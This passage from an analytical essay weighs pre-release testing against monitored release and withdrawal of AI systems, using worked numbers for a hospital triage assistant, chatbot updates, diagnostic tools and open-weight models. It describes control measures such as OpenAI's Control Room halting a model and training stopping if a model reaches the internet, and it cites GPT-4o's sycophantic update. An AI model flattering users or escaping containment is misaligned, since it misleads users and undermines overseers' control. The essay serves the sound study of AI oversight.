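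A written threshold can also become outdated. Drummond and colleagues point out that new treatments may appear during a two- or three-year scheme and change whether a device is worth its cost. The hospital board could allow for this by letting the decision-maker depart from the threshold, but only by a fixed date and with published reasons. If the date passes without a decision, the hospitals switch the assistant off.

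An expiry date alone may not be enough. French approval for the devices in these schemes lasts about three years, and renewal depends on new evidence, but the authorities never withdrew approval from any of them. A reviewer who dislikes conflict can always renew. The German app scheme is stricter because it limits the trial to 24 months. The board could similarly allow only one extension.

The study also needs funding. Between 2014 and 2019, England ran only five device schemes and Germany only ten, with public money paying for the studies. In France, where manufacturers paid, about 15 per cent of the devices assessed for coverage entered a scheme. Charging suppliers therefore makes more studies possible, but it gives suppliers more control over the evidence. To limit that control, the hospital board could take the money from the supplier at the start and choose the researchers itself.

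The person who decides whether to keep the assistant should not be the one who championed it. An executive who persuaded the board to buy it will be embarrassed to recommend withdrawing it, and may see ambiguous results as a reason to wait. The board could give the decision to its head of patient safety, who has less to lose by switching the assistant off.

Refunds give the supplier a financial reason to care about the results. Walker and colleagues describe a French agreement under which the manufacturer of risperidone, a schizophrenia drug, would refund part of the cost if studies failed to show that the drug helped patients stay on their medication. The hospital board could ask an independent third party to hold part of the fee until the study ends, to avoid the unpaid refunds that German insurers face. The board should also make withdrawing the system a requirement separate from any refund,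 because a large refund might tempt the board to keep a system that is harming patients.

### When liability helps and when it deters good systems

Making the supplier pay for harm gives it a reason to test carefully and to withdraw a bad system without waiting for an order. But it can keep good systems off the market. Suppose the supplier charges £2 million a year for the assistant, which has a 20 per cent chance of being bad and causing £20 million of harm a year. If the supplier had to pay for all of that harm, it would expect to pay £4 million a year, so it would refuse to sell the assistant. The hospitals would lose a system worth £4 million a year to them on average.

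Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, model this problem in two phases. In the first, a company pays for experiments and decides whether to introduce a product or abandon it. If it introduces the product, learning continues, perhaps at a different speed, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. A regulator can influence these decisions by requiring approval before release, ordering withdrawal afterwards or making the company liable for harm.

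Henry and colleagues conclude that the law should shield companies from liability when their product greatly benefits other people, because liability would discourage them from introducing it. When those benefits are small, liability usefully discourages companies from experimenting too much. They also find that approval rules, where regulators use them, should be lenient.

The triage assistant probably belongs in the first group, because patients gain much more from a good one than the supplier earns. A compromise would hold the supplier liable only for harm that follows a breach of its duties, such as hiding a known fault or failing to hand over monitoring data. That would protect an honest supplier from ruin while giving it a strong reason to report bad news. Lenient approval is harder to justify here, because it makes most sense when bad news leads promptly to withdrawal, and the record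 of health payers gives little reason to assume that it will.

Promising not to reopen a decision can also make sense. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to review its decision on an activity whose effects become clear only after it begins, but which is costly to undo. One reason to make such a promise is that a supplier may not pay to connect the assistant to hospital records if the board could cancel it at any moment. The board could reassure the supplier by reviewing value for money only on agreed dates, while keeping the right to stop the assistant immediately for safety reasons.

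That right is useful only if stopping works in practice. The board could switch the assistant off for a few hours every month and have nurses do triage without it. This would show whether the off switch works and whether staff can manage, and it would maintain the nurses' triage skills.

### How OpenAI's arrangements compare

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. In this form of staged release, the company now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

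OpenAI also uses thresholds that it wrote in advance. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold led to stronger safeguards but did not rule out release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It acknowledged that matching the rigor of such documents in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

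OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system does this by refusing the job's next request to run the model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). If Control Room itself fails, all such requests are blocked until it is working again. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

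Control Room applies to research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop. In the GPT-4o case, restoring the old version took about a day, but OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem and begin. With health treatments, reaching a decision often took years. A faster switch would have made little difference in most of these cases.

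OpenAI sets its own thresholds, reviews its own models and earns money when it releases them. Its staff know more about the models than anyone outside, so they should take part in the reviews. But a company that decides alone can change its thresholds when they become inconvenient, which is a reason to give someone outside the company the power to order a model's withdrawal.

### Monitoring and withdrawal under EU law

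The European Commission has had that power over general-purpose AI models since August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit with the Act's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI.

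These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them. The default also favours the developer, because a model can stay on the market unless the Commission builds a case against it. A German health app, by contrast, loses its place unless its maker proves a benefit.

The AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. Suppliers will have to monitor such systems throughout their lifetime, and hospitals will have to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. Until then, EU hospitals have to rely mainly on medical device law, which would normally cover a triage assistant. That law already requires makers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents, and it allows national authorities to order a dangerous device off the market.

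That law also limits a device's certificate to five years. The triage assistant will be obsolete after three, before the certificate expires, so the board would still need its own contract to set an earlier deadline for reconsidering the assistant.

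## The choice worked through with numbers

The hospital board can compare testing and monitored release in a single calculation, using illustrative amounts and probabilities. As before, the triage assistant has a 20 per cent chance of being bad and will be obsolete in three years. Releasing it untested and unmonitored is worth £12 million, and testing it for three months before release is worth £16.6 million.

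Suppose monitoring costs £1 million and produces results after three months of use. It flags 90 per cent of bad assistants and 5 per cent of good ones, so it is more accurate than the test, and its mistakes are independent of the test's. Let x be the chance that the evidence arrives in time and the board acts on it. Otherwise, the board keeps using the assistant for the full three years.

### Four plans compared

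If the board releases the assistant with monitoring but no test, the first three months bring an expected £1 million, which covers the cost of monitoring. If monitoring then fails to change anything, the remaining two and three-quarter years are worth 2.75 × 4 = £11 million. If it works, the board keeps 95 per cent of good assistants and 10 per cent of bad ones. Each remaining year is then worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = £7.2 million, or £19.8 million in total. The plan's value is therefore

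11 × (1 − x) + 19.8 × x = 11 + 8.8x.

If the board tests first and then monitors, it gets £1.6 million from the three months of use before monitoring reports. The last two and a half years are worth £16 million if monitoring fails and £16.9 million if it works. After paying £1 million each for the test and the monitoring, the board is left with

1.6 + 16 + 0.9x − 2 = 15.6 + 0.9x.

This assumes that the board commits to paying for monitoring before it knows the test result. The table shows all four plans in millions of pounds.

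| Plan | Formula | x = 0 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.8 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release alone | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Test, then release | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Monitored release, no test | 11 + 8.8x | 11.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| Test, then monitored release | 15.6 + 0.9x | 15.6 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.5 |

If the board is going to monitor anyway, perhaps because the law requires it, the test is worth adding when 15.6 + 0.9x is greater than 11 + 8.8x, which means when x is below 4.6 / 7.9, or about 0.58.

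A board that is free to skip monitoring should compare monitored release with the test alone, which raises the threshold to about 0.64. The threshold was 0.85 when monitoring was only as accurate as the test. It is lower here because monitoring gives more accurate evidence, which makes up for a greater risk that nobody uses it.

The test prevents much less harm when monitoring is reliable. If x is zero, a bad assistant that is released stays in use for three years, and the test prevents £9.8 million of expected harm. If x is 1, monitoring would remove most bad assistants after three months, so the test prevents only £1.7 million. In either case the test costs about £5 million, made up of the £1 million fee and about £4 million of benefit lost from good assistants through delay and false alarms.

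Without a test, raising reliability, x, by 0.1 adds £880,000 to the value of the release, so the board could spend up to that much on a binding withdrawal rule or an independent analyst. After a test, the same improvement adds only £90,000.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows how the threshold for adding the test to monitored release moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Test worth adding when x is below |
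|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Each withdrawal after release costs £5 million | 0.64 |
| A bad assistant causes a one-off £10 million of harm on release | 0.78 |
| The test is free, but still takes three months | 0.71 |
| The test cannot detect half the ways of being bad, so it flags only 45 per cent of bad assistants | 0.16 |

A withdrawal cost makes monitoring less attractive because the board withdraws the system more often when it has not tested first. If monitoring works, the board withdraws the system 22 per cent of the time without a test, at an expected cost of £1.1 million, compared with about 7 per cent of the time and £360,000 with a test.

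In the bottom row, the test flags 80 per cent of the bad assistants whose faults it can detect. It flags the other bad assistants only as often as good ones, 10 per cent of the time, so it flags 45 per cent of bad assistants overall. The row also assumes that monitoring can detect the faults the test can't, such as nurses deferring to the assistant too readily. Testing and then monitoring is worth 11.75 + 4.05x. The test is so weak that even poor monitoring is a better use of the board's money. Monitoring can also be worth its cost after such a test, which it never is in the original example. A board should ask what its test would miss before it concludes that a good result makes monitoring unnecessary.

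Some harm happens as soon as a bad system is released, and even perfect monitoring can't reverse it. Call this one-off harm H, in millions of pounds. The test reduces the chance of releasing a bad assistant from 20 to 4 per cent, so it reduces the expected one-off harm by 0.16 × H. Without counting H, adding the test costs £3.3 million when x is 1, so the test is worthwhile if H exceeds 3.3 / 0.16, or about £20.6 million. That is roughly the harm a bad assistant does in a year of ordinary use. When x is 0.8, the threshold falls to about £11 million.

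The formula gives late evidence no value, which is too low. If the board would certainly act on the report whenever it came, each month of delay would cost about £270,000. The value of monitored release would then not fall to £16.6 million, the value of testing first, until the report was a year late, arriving 15 months after release.

### Starting with a tenth of the patients

The board could instead use the assistant for a tenth of its patients for three months and expand only after a good signal. This first stage has an expected benefit of £100,000 and costs £1 million to monitor. If the signal is as accurate as before and certain to arrive, the plan is worth 0.1 − 1 + 19.8 = £18.9 million. That is £900,000 less than a full release with perfectly reliable monitoring, because most patients wait three months for a system that is probably good.

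Staged release has an advantage when the board is likely to hesitate, because a bad assistant then stays in use with a tenth of the patients instead of all of them. Suppose the evidence is 90 per cent likely to arrive and the board would withdraw a flagged assistant two times in three, so x is 0.6. Full monitored release is then worth £16.3 million. Staged release is worth £16.8 million, even if the assistant stays at a tenth of use for three years whenever the evidence doesn't arrive or the board fails to withdraw a flagged assistant. The board gets this advantage only if it resists pressure to expand without a good signal.

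A smaller sample may also make a bad assistant harder to detect, depending on how common the errors are. A tenth of the group's patients is about 4,500 people in three months. Suppose a good assistant would miss nine emergencies among them on average, a bad one would miss 18, and staff find every miss. A rule that stops the release at 15 misses would catch 79 per cent of bad assistants and wrongly stop 4 per cent of good ones. Staged release would then be worth £17.9 million, still more than testing first.

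For rarer errors, the original accuracy might require data from all 45,000 patients who arrive in three months. Cutting the sample to a tenth would roughly triple the chance error. If that error follows a bell curve, the best available rule would catch only 39 per cent of bad assistants and stop 11 per cent of good ones. The plan would then be worth £11.9 million, slightly less than releasing the assistant to everyone with no monitoring.

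So the board should set the size of the first stage by working out how many patients it needs to detect the harm it fears. Software companies face the same problem when they release new features. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) compares fixed schedules, such as 1, 5, 20 and then 50 per cent of users, with stages sized to give a statistical test enough data. The second approach often needed fewer users to detect a harmful change, but neither controlled risk consistently.

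More stages also take more time. When LinkedIn's method, *SQR* (2018), came out, the company was running over 5,000 experiments a year, and giving one experiment four stages was almost equivalent to running four in a row. The method therefore uses an early phase to limit risk and a later one to measure the effect precisely. A hospital board could similarly use the first few weeks to look for gross failures, then wait for a larger group before judging whether the assistant is worth its cost.

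### What the health record suggests about x

No health scheme has measured x, and the best-known figures from these schemes measure other things. Okediji and colleagues found that England's Cancer Drugs Fund had resolved 37 per cent of the uncertainties they examined, but a decision may depend on one uncertainty or several. If it depended on two, each with an independent 37 per cent chance of being resolved, the chance of a usable answer would be 14 per cent if the payer needed both resolved and 60 per cent if either was enough.

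An uncertainty can also be resolved without anybody acting on the answer. In four of the 12 appraisals in the sample, the drug's measured advantage over the comparison treatment shrank slightly as more data arrived, but the preliminary results do not show whether this changed any decision.

Of the 24 European device schemes, 22 ended in confirmation or extension, but that figure is no more useful for estimating x, because it doesn't show how often payers dropped bad devices. Federici and colleagues do give a reason to be pessimistic about the evidence itself, which is that the studies within each country had similar designs and did not appear to be tailored to the device or to the main doubts about it.

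Two-thirds of the American cancer drug approvals that failed their confirmatory trials were reversed, which is the most relevant figure for whether people act on bad results. If the board were equally willing to act, its evidence would need about a 95 per cent chance of arriving in time for monitored release to beat testing first. But trials of German health apps took 20 months on average, and at that speed monitored release of the assistant would be worth only £15.3 million, even if the board were certain to act.

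A triage study should be faster. But for a board with no binding commitments, an x of 0.4 to 0.6 seems a reasonable guess, and in that range testing first is better than full monitored release. A board could defend an x above 0.64 if it has given someone independent the power to switch the assistant off and has agreed a date on which the assistant goes off by default.

The board can also estimate x from the hospital group's own history. If ten of the group's last 20 serious safety findings led to a change within three months, that would suggest an x of about 0.5. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73, but the estimate would at least be based on the people who will make the decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* also suggests checking whether findings wait in a queue for repairs, since a queue indicates that the organisation lacks capacity to act rather than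 information.

### A chatbot update that the developer can roll back

For a chatbot update, the decision usually depends on how long a bad version stays in use. Suppose, again for illustration, that one update in ten is bad. A good update is worth £100,000 a day until the next one replaces it after 60 days, and a bad update loses £300,000 a day until the developer rolls it back. If another week of testing would catch half of the bad updates and reject no good ones, the delay would cost £630,000 in benefits on average. The testing would save an average of £15,000 for each day that a bad update would otherwise stay in use, so it would be worthwhile only if rolling one back took more than 42 days.

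According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and began to reverse it four days later.

Other faults are harder to notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its coding tool worse. Anthropic reversed them after 34, 15 and 4 days. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems.

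All three reversals took less than 42 days, so in the illustrative example an extra week of testing would not have been worthwhile for any of them. A quicker test might have been worthwhile. If it delayed release by a day and caught just as many bad updates, it would cost £90,000 and would pay for itself if rolling back took more than six days. The four-day fault was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them the instruction lowered performance by 3 per cent. The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions.

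The calculation changes if an update causes harm that a rollback can't undo, such as injury to a user who follows dangerous health advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If a bad update seriously harmed one user in a million each week, a full release would harm about 500 people in its first week, and a release to 1 per cent of users would harm about five. But a small first stage helps only if somebody measures the relevant harm, and OpenAI did not do so in its small trial of the flattering update.

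### A hospital diagnostic tool

A hospital can withdraw a diagnostic tool, but it may take a long time to learn that it should. For such tools, x, the reliability of monitoring, usually determines whether monitored release is better than testing first. Suppose a tool reads scans for a cancer that takes about a year to become obvious if the hospital misses it. With three months of use and a year of follow-up, the monitoring report would come 15 months after release. Using the triage figures, monitored release would then be worth exactly as much as testing first if the hospital were certain to act on the report, and less if there were any doubt.

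A test on the hospital's own patients is especially useful when the developer's figures come from elsewhere. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model from the medical records company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers measured its AUC at 0.63, far below the advertised performance. With a silent trial, a hospital could find a gap like that before any clinician relied on the tool.

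Many hospitals don't monitor their tools at all. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed a survey of American hospitals and adjusted the results for those that did not reply. Among hospitals using machine learning in 2024, 58.1 per cent evaluated and monitored it after introducing it. The average x across these hospitals is probably well below 0.58, because a hospital can monitor a tool and still get its evidence too late or ignore it. The survey figure matches the threshold of 0.58 only by coincidence.

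Responsibility for monitoring is also divided. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers track changes in the model while hospitals check whether it is safe in their daily work. Either group may see less when organisations do not share their data.

National recall records suggest how long problems can take to surface. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices on the American market, of which 43 had been recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. In a slightly later set of 950 devices, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls of 60 devices. When their study ended, 59 per cent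 of the recalls were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. These records can't supply a value for x either, because a recall may only require a repair and the records leave out bad devices that have not been recalled.

Some evidence suggests that testing before release helps. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. Much of that gap may reflect differences between the devices. After adjustment, they estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7 per cent chance with one, but both estimates were very uncertain.

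A hospital should therefore test a diagnostic tool on its own patients first, unless it can show that its monitoring would find missed diagnoses quickly and that somebody would act on them.

### A dangerous model with downloadable weights

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so x is effectively zero for that release. The choice depends on the expected irrecoverable harm, which is the chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster multiplied by the damage it would add.

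Suppose a model has the same 20 per cent chance of being bad, and a test wrongly flags 10 per cent of good models. Publishing a good model is worth £27.5 million, and publishing a bad one causes £10 billion of harm. The developer should publish a model that passes only if the test misses fewer than

(0.72 / 0.2) × (27.5 / 10,000) = 1 per cent of bad models.

The triage test misses 20 per cent of bad models, so a pass on a test of that quality would be far from enough to justify release. A developer would also find it hard to show that a test misses fewer than 1 per cent, because by the rule for rare failures, the test would have to catch about 300 independent examples of bad models without missing any.

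The test also has to cover versions of the model that people have modified to remove its restraints. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and the modified versions, and calls for suspending release whenever a model crosses a red line in any area of risk.

The size of the harm depends partly on what is already available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an approach based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. If existing models would allow nine-tenths of the damage anyway, the £10 billion falls to £1 billion, and the test could miss almost 10 per cent of bad models. But the report also warns that small increases can add up. Ten releases that each add an independent 0.2 per cent chance of disaster together add about 2 per cent,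 even if each looks acceptable compared with the one before.

Delay can also reduce the harm if defenders use the time. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its models' weights, describes its release policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company assesses both the model and whether the outside world is ready for it, and favours staged releases, choosing the most open option the evidence supports. For example, a developer could offer a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. This would reveal some kinds of misuse while the developer could still respond, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

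A developer can always hold back a model until it publishes the weights. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company that releases a model only on its own servers could still limit the damage if it regretted the release. A developer that publishes weights has to make the right decision beforehand, so it should spend money on better tests and stronger defences before spending any on plans for withdrawal.
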